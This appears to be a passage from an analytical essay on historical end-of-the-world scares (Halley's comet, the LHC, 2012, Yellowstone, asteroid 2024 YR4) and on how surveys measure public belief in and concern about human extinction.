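The company Air Liquide sampled the air in Paris during the comet's passage and found no poison. Later calculations suggest the tail missed the Earth by at least 400,000 kilometres, about the distance to the Moon.

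### The Large Hadron Collider, 2008

Flammarion had speculated about a danger that other scientists dismissed. The alarm over the Large Hadron Collider came mostly from people outside the field, and the physicists running the machine denied the danger from the start.

In some theories of physics, high-energy proton collisions can produce microscopic black holes. Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes give off radiation, which would make ones this small disappear almost instantly. Critics answered that nobody had observed this radiation, and that if Hawking was wrong, a black hole might sink into the Earth and slowly consume it. In March 2008, two of these critics, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. A judge dismissed the case that September.

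The physicists also had a reply that didn't depend on Hawking radiation. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, often with more energy than the collider can produce. Critics reasonably objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the planet, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay. So in 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. Cosmic rays hit these stars too, so if the black holes were dangerous, the old stars that astronomers observe would have been destroyed long ago.

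Readers could easily misunderstand a remark in this argument. In Project Syndicate, Rothman recalls writing about a Russian physicist's claim that black holes radiate away only half their mass. If the claim was correct, he had said, black holes made at the collider "might actually survive long enough to be taken seriously". He meant that physicists would take them seriously as objects to study, but readers thought he meant they were a threat to the Earth. The online argument then moved on to whether he and the Russian were properly qualified.

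When engineers switched on the collider on 10 September 2008, they only sent protons around the ring and did not make them collide, though many people expected the danger to begin that day. A fault stopped the machine nine days later, and the first collisions took place in November 2009. Indian newspapers reported that a teenage girl had killed herself after watching television programmes about the experiment, and that her father attributed her death to the programmes. Rothman says the predictions provoked widespread fear, but his evidence is mainly the lawsuits, and one or two determined people can bring a lawsuit.

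### December 2012

The fear that the world would end on 21 December 2012 came from modern interpretations of the ancient Maya calendar, not from a scientific forecast. The Maya counted days in a cycle of about 5,125 years, and one cycle finished around that date. Some writers took this to mark the end of the world, or at least a great transformation. The Maya themselves don't seem to have thought so, since an inscription at Palenque in Mexico mentions an anniversary in the year 4772. Believers later also claimed that Nibiru, an imaginary planet, would hit the Earth. The film *2012* added to the confusion with a marketing website for a fictitious scientific institute.

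NASA became involved because people kept asking it about Nibiru. David Morrison, an astronomer there, answered thousands of questions and said that some came from young people who were thinking of suicide. In a page of answers on its website, the agency compared the Maya calendar to a kitchen calendar, which ends on 31 December without the world ending, and explained that a planet about to hit the Earth would already be visible to the naked eye. It also released a video called *Why the World Didn't End Yesterday* more than a week before the predicted date. A NASA spokesman said that 200 to 300 people a day were by then asking about the end of the world, whereas the agency normally received about 90 enquiries a week on all subjects.

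A poll from earlier that year gives a broader picture. Ipsos' *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World* (2012) reports on online interviews with 16,262 adults in 21 countries in March 2012. These are the overall results:

| Statement | Agreed | Agreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| The world will end in my lifetime | 14% | 4% |
| The end of the Maya calendar in 2012 marks the end of the world | 10% | 2% |
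| I have felt anxiety or fear because the world will end in 2012 | 8% | 2% |

People who expected the world to end in their lifetime did not always believe in the Maya date. In Indonesia, 19% expected the end in their lifetime but only 4% believed in the Maya date, so many evidently expected the world to end at some other time. China had the highest share of believers in the Maya date, at 20%. The respondents were members of an online panel, and in 2012 much of the population in Indonesia and China had no internet access. IBTimes UK's *Apocalypse 2012* (2012) nevertheless claimed in its headline that 10% of the world's population believed the prediction.

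Levy draws on this poll when he remarks that few of those who expected the end in 2012 took out large loans, and that few seem to have lost sleep or made sure to visit their loved ones. He makes a similar point about the Millerites, Americans who expected Christ's return in the 1840s. There were thousands of them, but there are only a few reports, mostly anecdotal, of anyone giving up a business.

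Behaviour is a good test of belief when the belief gives people a clear reason to act. It works fairly well for the 10%, who had agreed to a date nine months away, but badly for most of the 14%, because a 20-year-old who expects the world to end sometime in the next sixty years should still go to work and repay a loan. Levy also misreports the poll by taking 8% as the share who named December 2012, when it is the share who said they had been anxious or afraid. At least some of the people he uses to show that hardly anyone lost sleep had therefore told Ipsos they had been worried. They may have been exaggerating, or clicking through the statements without much thought, but Levy has no figures on sleep or loans to set against their answers.

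People's behavior in December suggests more curiosity than terror. Rothman mentions hotels in Yucatán that were full in the weeks around the date. In the French village of Bugarach, which was supposed to survive, the authorities closed the mountain to keep crowds away, and journalists far outnumbered the believers they had come to see.

### Yellowstone

Rumours about the supervolcano under Yellowstone keep coming back because there is no single date that could disprove them. They usually begin with a real finding or event. In December 2013, for example, seismologists at the University of Utah announced that the magma body under the park was about two and a half times as large as earlier images had shown. The estimate rose because the images were better, and the magma itself hadn't grown, but some reports treated the news as a sign of greater danger.

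The next March somebody filmed bison running along a road in the park. A magnitude 4.8 earthquake, the strongest there in more than thirty years, followed soon after, and the video spread as evidence that the animals were fleeing an eruption. A park spokesman pointed out that they had been running further into the park, and that bison sometimes run. People also took a long series of small earthquakes in 2017 and the revival of Steamboat Geyser in 2018 as warnings of an eruption, and a similar story about animals leaving spread in July 2025.

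The US Geological Survey has answered each rumour about Yellowstone in much the same way. It explains that Yellowstone has about 1,500 to 2,500 measurable earthquakes in an ordinary year, that geysers depend on shallow water rather than deep magma, and that it would expect its instruments to detect much stronger earthquakes and rapid swelling of the ground before a large eruption. Since 2018 the Survey's scientists and their partners have also published a weekly column about the volcano, so this information is usually available before a new rumour starts.

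There are no good figures on how many people these rumours frightened. Recorded visits to the park rose from about 3.2 million in 2013 to 3.5 million in 2014 and 4.1 million in 2015. That passes Levy's test, but only for the people who chose to come, since anyone who was really worried would have gone somewhere else.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers themselves published odds high enough to worry people about one asteroid, 2024 YR4. They discovered it with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, and within a week they had worked out that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 60 metres wide, and Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026) compares the energy it would have released over a city to that of several atomic bombs. It could have caused a terrible local disaster, but it was never an existential or even a catastrophic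 risk.

Astronomers rate asteroids on the Torino Scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. Level 0 covers objects that are too small to matter or have a negligible chance of hitting, and level 1 is a routine discovery. Objects at levels 2 to 4 deserve astronomers' attention, those at 5 to 7 are threatening, and those at 8 to 10 are certain to hit, with effects ranging from local destruction to a global disaster. *2024 YR4* (2026) calls the scale "semi-arbitrary" and notes that the vast majority of the objects on astronomers' lists never get above 0. One later asteroid, about a hundred metres across, reached level 1 with only a 1 in 8,300 chance of impact.

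By late January 2025 the odds of 2024 YR4 hitting Earth had passed 1%, which put an asteroid of its size at level 3. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) describes the asteroid as the most significant impact threat in almost two decades. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issued its first threat notice. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. The European Space Agency (ESA), which does its own calculations, peaked at 2.8%. NASA's figure fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. By 24 February it was 0.004%, and the asteroid was back at level 0.

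Scientific American calls 2024 YR4 the most dangerous space rock ever discovered. That is defensible if it refers only to the odds of impact, but Apophis reached level 4 on the Torino scale in December 2004, the highest rating any asteroid has received. The odds for Apophis peaked slightly lower, at 2.7%, for an impact in April 2029. It rated higher because it is about 340 metres wide, with nearly 200 times the volume of 2024 YR4, and could devastate a region rather than a city. On 27 December, the day the odds peaked, astronomers found Apophis in images from the previous March, and the longer record of its path ruled out the 2029 impact. Hardly anyone paid attention to the asteroid because the Indian Ocean tsunami had killed more than 200,000 people the day before. Astronomers have since ruled out an impact by Apophis for at least a century.

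### Why the odds rise before they vanish

Both asteroids seemed to become more dangerous for weeks or days, and then the odds of an impact suddenly fell and they turned out to be harmless. The odds normally behave this way as observations improve, though it looks as if the astronomers made a mistake.

Suppose astronomers know roughly where an asteroid will be when it reaches the Earth's orbit. Its possible positions lie along a line 1,000,000 kilometres long that includes the Earth, and it is equally likely to be anywhere on that line. (In reality some positions are likelier than others, but the pattern is the same.) The Earth is 12,742 kilometres across, so it covers about 1.3% of the line, which is also the chance of an impact.

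More observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on the line, it now covers about 3.2% of it. The chance of impact has more than doubled, although neither the asteroid nor the Earth has changed course. Finally the line shrinks to 100,000 kilometres and no longer includes the Earth, so the chance falls to zero.

The odds can rise or fall at the second step. If they were certain to rise, astronomers could have given the higher figure at the start. In this example, the new observations will either leave the Earth on the line, with a 3.2% chance of impact, or take it off, with no chance. The two outcomes must average to the original 1.3%, so the first has a probability of about 40% (0.4 × 3.2% is 1.3%) and the second about 60%. Most asteroids therefore drop out straight away, and few people hear of them. Asteroids become famous when their odds keep rising.

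A rise from 1.3% to 3.2% still means the risk is larger. But of 32 asteroids that reached odds of 1 in 32, about 31 would miss. It is therefore more accurate to expect the risk to disappear than to expect it to reach 10% and then 50%, as somebody who watched it climb from 1% to 3% in the news might.

### The Moon, and what the public made of it

When 2024 YR4 faded from view in the spring of 2025, it still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. An impact would not have endangered anyone on the ground, but Narrett, Pravec and Thomas warn in *JWST observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 rule out a 2032 lunar impact* that it could have affected satellites around the Earth and people working on the Moon. Most astronomers did not expect to see the asteroid again until 2028. But according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), one team found two short periods in February 2026 when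 the James Webb Space Telescope might just be able to see it.

The telescope found the asteroid on 18 and 26 February, and the new positions reduced the uncertainty in its path more than thirtyfold. Narrett and colleagues predict that it will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800, or about 21,200 kilometres above the surface. The odds of an impact again fell from a few per cent to nothing. Universe Today (2026) shows the change in two NASA images. In the first, a wide band of possible positions crosses the Moon, and in the second, a much smaller band lies well clear of it.

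It is much less clear how people felt, as nobody seems to have published a survey that tracked their worry through those weeks. ESA writes that the asteroid "captured global attention", and an essay in UnHerd describes the public as "riveted", though it gives no figures and wrongly says the Torino Scale runs from zero to eight. Attention isn't the same as fear, and a level 3 rating is meant to attract attention, mostly from astronomers.

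### Reports of panic with nothing to compare them with

The records are most useful for showing how a warning changed as it spread. Anyone can compare what Flammarion said in January with what a newspaper reported him saying in April, or the Ipsos release with the headline about it. The records can also show that a particular person took a warning seriously, such as someone who sealed up a keyhole. They are very poor evidence of how many people took a warning seriously, or of what those people would have done without it.

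Even if the Cleveland newspaper was right that thousands of miners stayed at home because of the comet, a historian would still want to know how many stayed at home on an ordinary day, whether men at other pits turned up, and whether there was a dispute over wages. It is even harder to tell whether the comet led to more suicides. At the rate recorded in 1910, about forty Americans killed themselves every day, and some of them would have been talking about the comet because everybody was. A few newspaper stories can't show whether the number went up. Researchers would need daily figures for that May and for other years.

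Journalists also chose what to record. A reporter looking for frightened people could usually find some, and had no reason to write about their calm neighbours. NASA's count of enquiries in 2012 is better evidence because it can be compared with a normal level. On its spokesman's figures, enquiries rose to at least fifteen times that level. Some of those people were frightened and others were probably just curious, but the count doesn't separate them. Ipsos did ask people about fear, but one poll can't show whether the 8% would have been anxious about something else in another year.

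Researchers missed an opportunity to study public worry better during the alarm over the asteroid 2024 YR4. The official odds of impact rose and fell on known dates within about a month, while the public could see no change in the asteroid itself. By asking a fresh sample of people each day how worried they were, researchers could have tested whether worry rose with the odds and fell as quickly as they did.

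## Surveys of who expects the end and what they want done about it

In 1950 the polling company Gallup found that 19% of Americans thought another world war would end mankind. Gallup asked what such a war would do, not whether people expected one, so the 19% could include people who thought no government would be mad enough to start it. In the same year Szilard described on national radio a bomb that could kill everybody, but there is no earlier figure to show whether his warning made a difference.

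### What the questions asked

In a 2013 survey, Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley instead asked more than 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for probabilities. This is the survey in which Pinker found evidence of fatalism. Randle's *Many fear the worst for humanity* reports that 24% of respondents put the risk of humans being wiped out within a century at 50% or more, and 54% put the risk of "our way of life" ending at least that high.

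"The end of our way of life" is vague, and respondents could have taken it to mean anything from nuclear war to the end of cheap petrol. The 50% cut-off is also a problem, because people often answer 50% when they mean that they have no idea, and all of them would have counted as pessimists. Far fewer respondents gave 70% or more, only 10% for extinction and 30% for the end of our way of life. Randle and Eckersley think people were probably expressing a general fear and a loss of faith in progress rather than giving considered estimates.

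They also asked how people should respond. In the whole sample, 78% agreed that "we need to transform our worldview and way of life", which the researchers labelled activism. The grim statement that Pinker quotes, about looking after ourselves and those we love, got 48%, and they labelled it nihilism. A final conflict between good and evil was seen by 36% (47% in the United States). Because the activist and nihilist figures add up to 126%, at least 26% of the sample must have agreed with both statements. So more than half of the people who agreed with the nihilist statement, which Pinker reads as a sign of giving up, also wanted to transform our worldview and way of life.

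In April 2022 the Pew Research Center asked 10,156 American adults whether "we are living in the end times", and 39% said yes. Pew recruits its panel by picking home addresses at random, so its figures describe the country better than most online polls do. Answers varied widely by religion. Among members of historically Black Protestant churches, 76% said yes, compared with 63% of evangelical Protestants, 27% of Catholics and 23% of people with no religion. Some in that last group presumably meant something other than the biblical end times.

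Only 10% of Americans told Pew that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime, and even in the historically Black churches only 22% did. Some Christians believe that the end times began with Jesus himself, so they can believe they are living in the end times without expecting him to return soon. Christianity Today's *Amid the Mayan Calendar Hysteria, Some Interesting 'End Times' Research* (2012) reports that nearly four in ten Americans took recent natural disasters as evidence of the biblical end times. That figure, from a December 2012 Public Religion Research Institute survey, is close to Pew's for the belief that we are living in the end times, though the questions differed.

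A woman might think that the end times have begun, that Jesus will return centuries from now and that humanity will then live on in a new world. She would say yes to Pew's question but no to the 2012 Ipsos question, which asked whether the world would end in her lifetime. If Randle and Eckersley asked her for the chance that humans would be wiped out, she might answer zero. A man with no religion who thinks a world war would kill everyone, but doesn't expect one, would belong to Gallup's 19% and to none of the other groups.

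The questions behind the 19% in 1950 and the 39% in 2022 concerned different events, and neither measured fear, so the figures don't show that fear doubled.

### The End of World Beliefs Scale

People who say the world is about to end mean different things by it. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), the psychologist Matthew Billet explains that some mean human extinction, some mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some mean a comet or solar flare destroying the planet. Billet and three other psychologists designed a questionnaire to separate the parts of such beliefs (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*).

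The team first ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, some of them students, and settled on 25 items that measure five dimensions. In mid-2025 they gave the questionnaire to 1,409 American adults, who were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims or people with no religion. Of the 3,488 participants across all the studies, only these 1,409 answered the questions about how to respond to global risks.

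The team randomly assigned each of these respondents one of five kinds of risk: economic (such as a debt crisis), environmental (such as natural disasters), geopolitical (such as nuclear war), societal (such as a pandemic) or technological (such as AI). Respondents rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, describes extreme action as spending 10% of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, or completely overthrowing the government and the social order.

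Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) describe how the dimensions were related to the answers:

| Dimension | What a high score means | People with higher scores tended to |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | The end will come soon | see the risk as more severe and support extreme action more |
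| Human cause | People will bring about the end | see the risk as more severe |
| Divine cause | God or another supernatural force will bring it about | support extreme action less |
| Personal control | I can influence what happens | tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |
| Emotional valence | The end will turn out to be good | tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |

Accounts of the paper differ slightly on the views of people who blamed humans. UC Irvine's release, *Apocalypse now*, says that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action. Because this combines two beliefs, the support could have come mainly from people who thought the end was near. Petrova and StudyFinds report that people who blamed humans saw global risks as more severe, which is the safer finding.

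StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variance in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variance in how much risk they would tolerate. Variance measures how widely answers spread around the average, and 15% of it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39. Guessing each respondent's severity rating from these beliefs would give a typical error about 8% smaller than guessing the average for everyone. Most predictors in attitude surveys do worse, but these beliefs still leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

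The same article calls these beliefs better predictors of "risk behavior" than politics or income, but the survey measured no behaviour. The comparison with politics is also confusing, because the article sets the 15% beside the finding that conservatism explained less than 6% of the variation in end-of-world beliefs, which doesn't show how well conservatism predicts what people think of a pandemic. The beliefs did, however, still predict the answers after the team controlled for neuroticism and conservatism and, in further checks, for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

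### Who expects it soon

In the main survey, 28.9% of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Felton applies this figure to the United States and Canada, but UBC Psychology gives it for the American sample alone. Even for the United States it is rough, because the team wanted enough people from each religious group to compare, for example, Muslims with Catholics, and a sample designed that way is poor for estimating the views of the whole population. StudyFinds says the figure agrees with national polls in which 29% to 39% of Americans said they were living in the end times. The agreement may well be a coincidence, given how few of Pew's respondents expected Jesus to return in their lifetime.

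Among the Christian groups, evangelicals were the most likely to think that the end was close, that God would cause it and that it would turn out well. Muslims had the highest average on all five dimensions. People with no religion scored lowest on closeness and divine causes, and didn't expect anything good to come of the end. But they were about as likely as everyone else to think humans could cause it. Most respondents in every group thought humans would play some part.

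This gives some support to the claim that science supplies the stories people fear, since scientists have warned about most of the man-made dangers of the last eighty years. The support isn't strong, because a belief that humans will bring about the end could come from a climate report, a war or a sermon on human wickedness, and the dimension doesn't distinguish between these sources.

Younger people generally held stronger end-of-world beliefs than older ones, perhaps partly because they have longer left to live. "In my lifetime" covers about sixty years for a woman of 20 but about ten for a woman of 80, so the two could agree about when the world will end and still give different answers. However, the beliefs did not decline with age among evangelicals, and they seemed to grow stronger with age among Muslims, even though an old person who expects to see the end must think it is only a few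 years away.

### Does expecting the end make people passive?

In Billet and colleagues' survey, people who thought the end was near were more willing than others to support drastic action against the risk they had read about. This contradicts the simplest version of the idea, suggested by earlier research, that people who expect the end care less about the future. Pinker assumes something similar when he worries about fatalism.

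The idea that expecting the end makes people passive fits those who leave the end to God better, since they were less willing to support measures such as martial law. But opposing martial law is an odd sign of passivity. A devout, law-abiding person might refuse to overthrow the government and still give money to flood victims or vote for cleaner energy. To test whether belief in a divine end makes people passive, researchers would need to offer them something modest and practical to do, such as writing to a politician.

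People can also believe in human and divine causes at once, and Muslims scored highest on both. A believer who thinks God will end the world because of human wickedness, as in the story of Noah, has a motive to reform people's conduct. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes as mixed. It mentions a study of mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal rather than outright destruction.

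The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end would be good also supported extreme action. Someone who welcomes the apocalypse seems to have no reason to prevent it. One possible explanation is that the "extreme action" wasn't entirely preventive. Someone who hopes a better world will follow the collapse of this one might like the idea of overthrowing the social order for its own sake. Checking this would require analysing the answers to the three measures separately, since nobody would expect such a person to be equally keen on a larger budget for pandemic research.

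It is easier to see why such people tolerated more risk. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can bear threats that distress others. A related idea has some experimental support. In two of the five studies in *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016), people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity than people who didn't. In the other three, thinking about symbolic immortality (living on through one's achievements or descendants, for example) made believers in the soul more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end. This makes sense, because symbolic immortality depends on humanity surviving.

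Billet and colleagues' results are all correlations, and the causes could run the other way. Someone terrified of pandemics may conclude that the world will end soon. Randomly assigning people to different risks doesn't solve this, because the researchers didn't assign their beliefs. Some people also tend to agree with any strong statement in a questionnaire, which could make those who expect a near end look more alarmed and radical than they are. This tendency would not explain the result for divine causes, where people who agreed with one set of statements tended to reject the other.

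In UC Irvine's release, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse "undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change". His survey measured belief, so it can't show whether dread has this effect. He also says in the release that people who think the end is near care deeply about the future. Both statements could be true if dread discourages people and belief alone does not.

### How likely extinction would have to be

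Coleman and colleagues asked people how high the chance of extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% among 185 Americans in July 2022 and 40% among 143 people in China in February 2023. Both thresholds are well above the median estimates of extinction that the team collected, which were 5% in the United States and 15% in China.

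An American who gave both median answers would put the chance of extinction at 5% but would make it the top priority only if the chance were six times as large, at 30%. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths, meaning the number who would die multiplied by the chance of its happening, are 400 million at 5% and 2.4 billion at 30%. On these answers, 400 million expected deaths are too few to make a problem the top priority. For someone who gave both Chinese medians, the danger would have to become only about 2.7 times as large, going from 1.2 billion expected deaths to 3.2 billion.

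It is better to compare each person's two answers than the medians, which may come from different people. In the American survey, 71% set a threshold above their own estimate, as did 64% in China. Most people in both samples therefore thought extinction was, by their own standards, too unlikely to be the top priority.

In the same American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", but 71% had thresholds that implied the opposite, so at least 34% of respondents must have contradicted themselves. It is easy to agree that preventing everyone's death should come first when the question doesn't mention any other priorities.

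In March 2024 the team asked another 251 Americans to rank eight issues. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Respondents disagreed about extinction more than about any other issue, so some must have ranked it near the top and others near the bottom.

This was not because they thought nothing could be done. In the 2022 survey, 92% said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, and in three of the surveys, 66% to 70% of respondents thought extinction would be bad. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 2024 respondents rated governments' ability to make a meaningful difference at 5.8 and ordinary citizens' at 3.0. People who do nothing about extinction may therefore be leaving it to the government rather than assuming it can't be prevented.

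### How firm the percentages are

The American median was 5% in both July 2022 and March 2024. Between those dates, ChatGPT came out and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. If science makes people more afraid, such a famous scientific warning should have made Americans think extinction much more likely. These two figures show no sign of that, though samples this small could miss a modest rise.

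Even the median of 5% may be too high, because respondents answered on a scale from 0% to 100%, which is badly suited to rare events. Ord puts the risk from asteroids at 1 in a million, or 0.0001%. Someone who thought the total risk of extinction was similarly low would have to type several zeros or choose between 0% and 1%. About a quarter of respondents answered below 1%. A minority of very high answers pulled the 2022 survey's average up to 20%, four times the median.

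Coleman and colleagues warn that many people struggle with probabilities and that the wording may matter a lot. They cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants expected humanity to die out within 100 years. This is compatible with their own results, because someone who puts the chance at 5% thinks humanity will probably survive the century, and would say so if asked for a date. But a newspaper could use the 3.1% figure to report that hardly anyone expects extinction soon, and the 5% figure to report that the public fears it as much as experts do.

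People can use such numbers loosely. In 2022, the median answers were that the world was spending 2% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction and should spend 11%. But 2% of global income is about two trillion dollars a year, an amount equal to most of the world's military spending.

Neither sample was a random selection of its country's people. The Americans came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the Chinese respondents came from a similar service called Lucid. In China the team excluded 59 of 202 people for failing a question that tested their attention, compared with 13 of 198 in the American survey. The difference between the two countries' estimates was not statistically significant, so the 15% is poor evidence that people in China are more pessimistic.

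### Two attempts to change people's priorities

People may rank extinction low because they set too high a threshold for how likely it must be before it becomes the top priority. If so, lowering that threshold should raise the ranking. Coleman and colleagues tested this on 1,000 Americans in January 2023. Half of them first considered a threat that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. All the participants then answered the same question about a threat to the whole world.

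To see the reasoning behind the first step, suppose a man says that a 20% chance of losing the city, with its one million people, would be enough. That is 200,000 expected deaths. A threat to eight billion people has the same expected deaths at a chance of only 1 in 40,000. If he now says 20% for the world as well, he may notice that he is treating eight billion lives like one million.

The median threshold for extinction was 20% among people who had not thought about the city and 9.5% among those who had. But both halves gave similar answers when asked how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five current issues, such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the averages were 0.54 and 0.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

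In a March 2023 study of another 568 Americans, the team spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching some of them to multiply the chance of an event by the harm it would do, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Of those taught, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to use the method in their answers. The lesson and instruction made no difference to their priorities, which averaged −0.69, against −0.68 among people who'd had no lesson, and barely changed the threshold.

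The lesson did lower the median estimate of the chance of extinction, which was 12% without it and 5% with it. Perhaps people who had just practised with probabilities thought harder about whether they really meant a number as high as 12%. If so, the lesson made extinction look less urgent by the method's own logic, and it isn't surprising that priorities didn't rise.

The researchers suspect that people's priorities are relatively fixed. The control groups in the two experiments make this hard to accept, because they gave opposite answers to nearly the same question. The January group leaned towards preventing extinction, at +0.54, and the March group towards current issues, at −0.68. That gap of 1.2 points is far larger than the effect of either treatment, although both groups were recruited from Prolific, two months apart. The questionnaires differed in wording and order, and everyone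 in January had just read about a risk that would kill everyone on Earth. The comparison isn't a proper experiment, but it suggests that a vivid scenario may shift priorities more than a lesson in arithmetic does.

### Whether losing the future counts

The lesson might also have failed because ranking healthcare above extinction is defensible if one counts lives. A 5% chance of extinction this century means 400 million expected deaths, or about 4 million a year. Roughly 60 million people die every year from all causes, and better healthcare could delay many of those deaths. Car crashes, which the respondents put last, kill about 1.2 million people a year. Extinction outweighs everything else only if one also counts the people who would never be born.

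The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment to test whether someone gives weight to humanity's future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of it to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead. The first difference involves far more deaths, but survivors of an 80% catastrophe can rebuild, and after extinction nobody can. A person who cares most about humanity's future should therefore find the second difference greater.

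Parfit did, and thought that most people would not. He was right. In a British sample of 1,251 and an American one of 855, divided at random among five versions of the question, these shares found the step to extinction worse:

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, and nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
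| A reminder that humanity could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to draw attention away from the victims' deaths. In Britain each roughly doubled the share, though the American result for sterilisation just missed statistical significance. A short reminder about the future raised the share at least as much. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think first of those who would die and tend to neglect what would be lost afterwards. The utopian version had the largest effect, so people also seem to care how good the future would be. That version is a generous test, though, because it describes a world without war, crime or sadness, which no scientist can offer.

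Answers also depend a lot on what else is in the question. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether extinction would be bad or not bad, 78% said bad. Coleman and colleagues let people answer "neither good nor bad"; about a quarter did, and the share who said bad was roughly ten points lower. The 183 Americans also rated work against extinction as more important to fund than education, healthcare and social security, averaging 5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equally important. But the people who had to rank eight issues in 2024 put healthcare and education well ahead of preventing extinction.

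People devoted to reducing existential risk answered Parfit's question very differently from the public. Schubert and colleagues surveyed 71 of them, who consistently judged the step to extinction to be worse, even without being reminded of the long-term consequences or told that the future would be a utopia. They were also young, and only 14% were women, so concern for the future was not all that set them apart from the public. But if their answers are typical, these specialists and the public disagree partly about how much the unborn matter, and better estimates of the risk would not settle that.

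## Polls on which hazards people worry about

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how likely each of nine hazards was to end the human race, and how concerned they were about it. The same people rated every hazard, so their levels of concern can be compared directly. Two-thirds were very or somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and 46% about AI.

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on a different question, in which 1,128 Americans could pick up to three causes of extinction as the most likely. The table compares the two surveys. Some of the 2023 likelihood ratings come from 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023), a radio station's summary of the first survey.

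| Possible cause | At least somewhat likely (2023) | At least somewhat concerned (2023) | One of the three likeliest (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 70% | 66% | 55% |
| Act of God or religious apocalypse | 62% | 42% | 12% |
| Pandemic | 56% | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 53% | 52% | 34% |
| Asteroid | 50% | 37% | 22% |
| AI | 44% | 46% | 16% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% | 2% |
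| Volcano or tsunami | not asked | not asked | 15% |

Nuclear weapons come first in every column, but the percentages depend heavily on the question. A quarter of Americans said they were concerned that aliens would end humanity, while 2% picked aliens as one of the most likely causes. Some people will tick "somewhat concerned" for almost anything on a list. The 46% for AI is well above the figure for aliens, so that habit doesn't explain all of it, but it doesn't mean that nearly half the country lives in fear.

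The 2023 ratings also show that people can think a disaster likely without worrying about it, much as Sjöberg found. Half thought an asteroid at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 37% were concerned. Those who thought it likely but weren't concerned may have expected it millions of years from now. The gap was widest for an act of God, at 20 points, possibly because some believers would welcome it. The two figures for AI were about the same.

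When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before naming any causes, only 43% of people said they were concerned. People report more worry once a pollster has named the hazard, which is odd because a nuclear war that killed everyone would also be the end of the human race. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than the broader event that includes it. But that term applies to judgments of probability, not worry, and a simpler explanation is that some people hadn't thought of nuclear weapons until YouGov mentioned them.

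### A war moved the British figures, and a pandemic hardly did

YouGov has put its pick-three question to the British public several times. YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most* gives the results for September 2016, when 38% picked nuclear war, 31% climate change, 27% a pandemic and 26% a meteor. By January 2022 COVID-19 had killed millions of people, yet the share picking a pandemic had risen only to 30%. Seeing humanity survive a pandemic may have reassured people. The share picking climate change rose more, to 42%, over a period when scientific warnings, school strikes and heatwaves all occurred.

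When YouGov repeated the question after Russia invaded Ukraine, 61% picked nuclear war, up from 43% in January, while the other causes had hardly moved. This rise is some of the best evidence against the claim that science drives these fears, because scientists had not discovered anything new about nuclear weapons in those few weeks. However, the poll measured what people thought was likely, not how they felt about it. London CND, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, reports in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* that the figure fell to just over half in 2023 and reached about two-thirds in January 2025.

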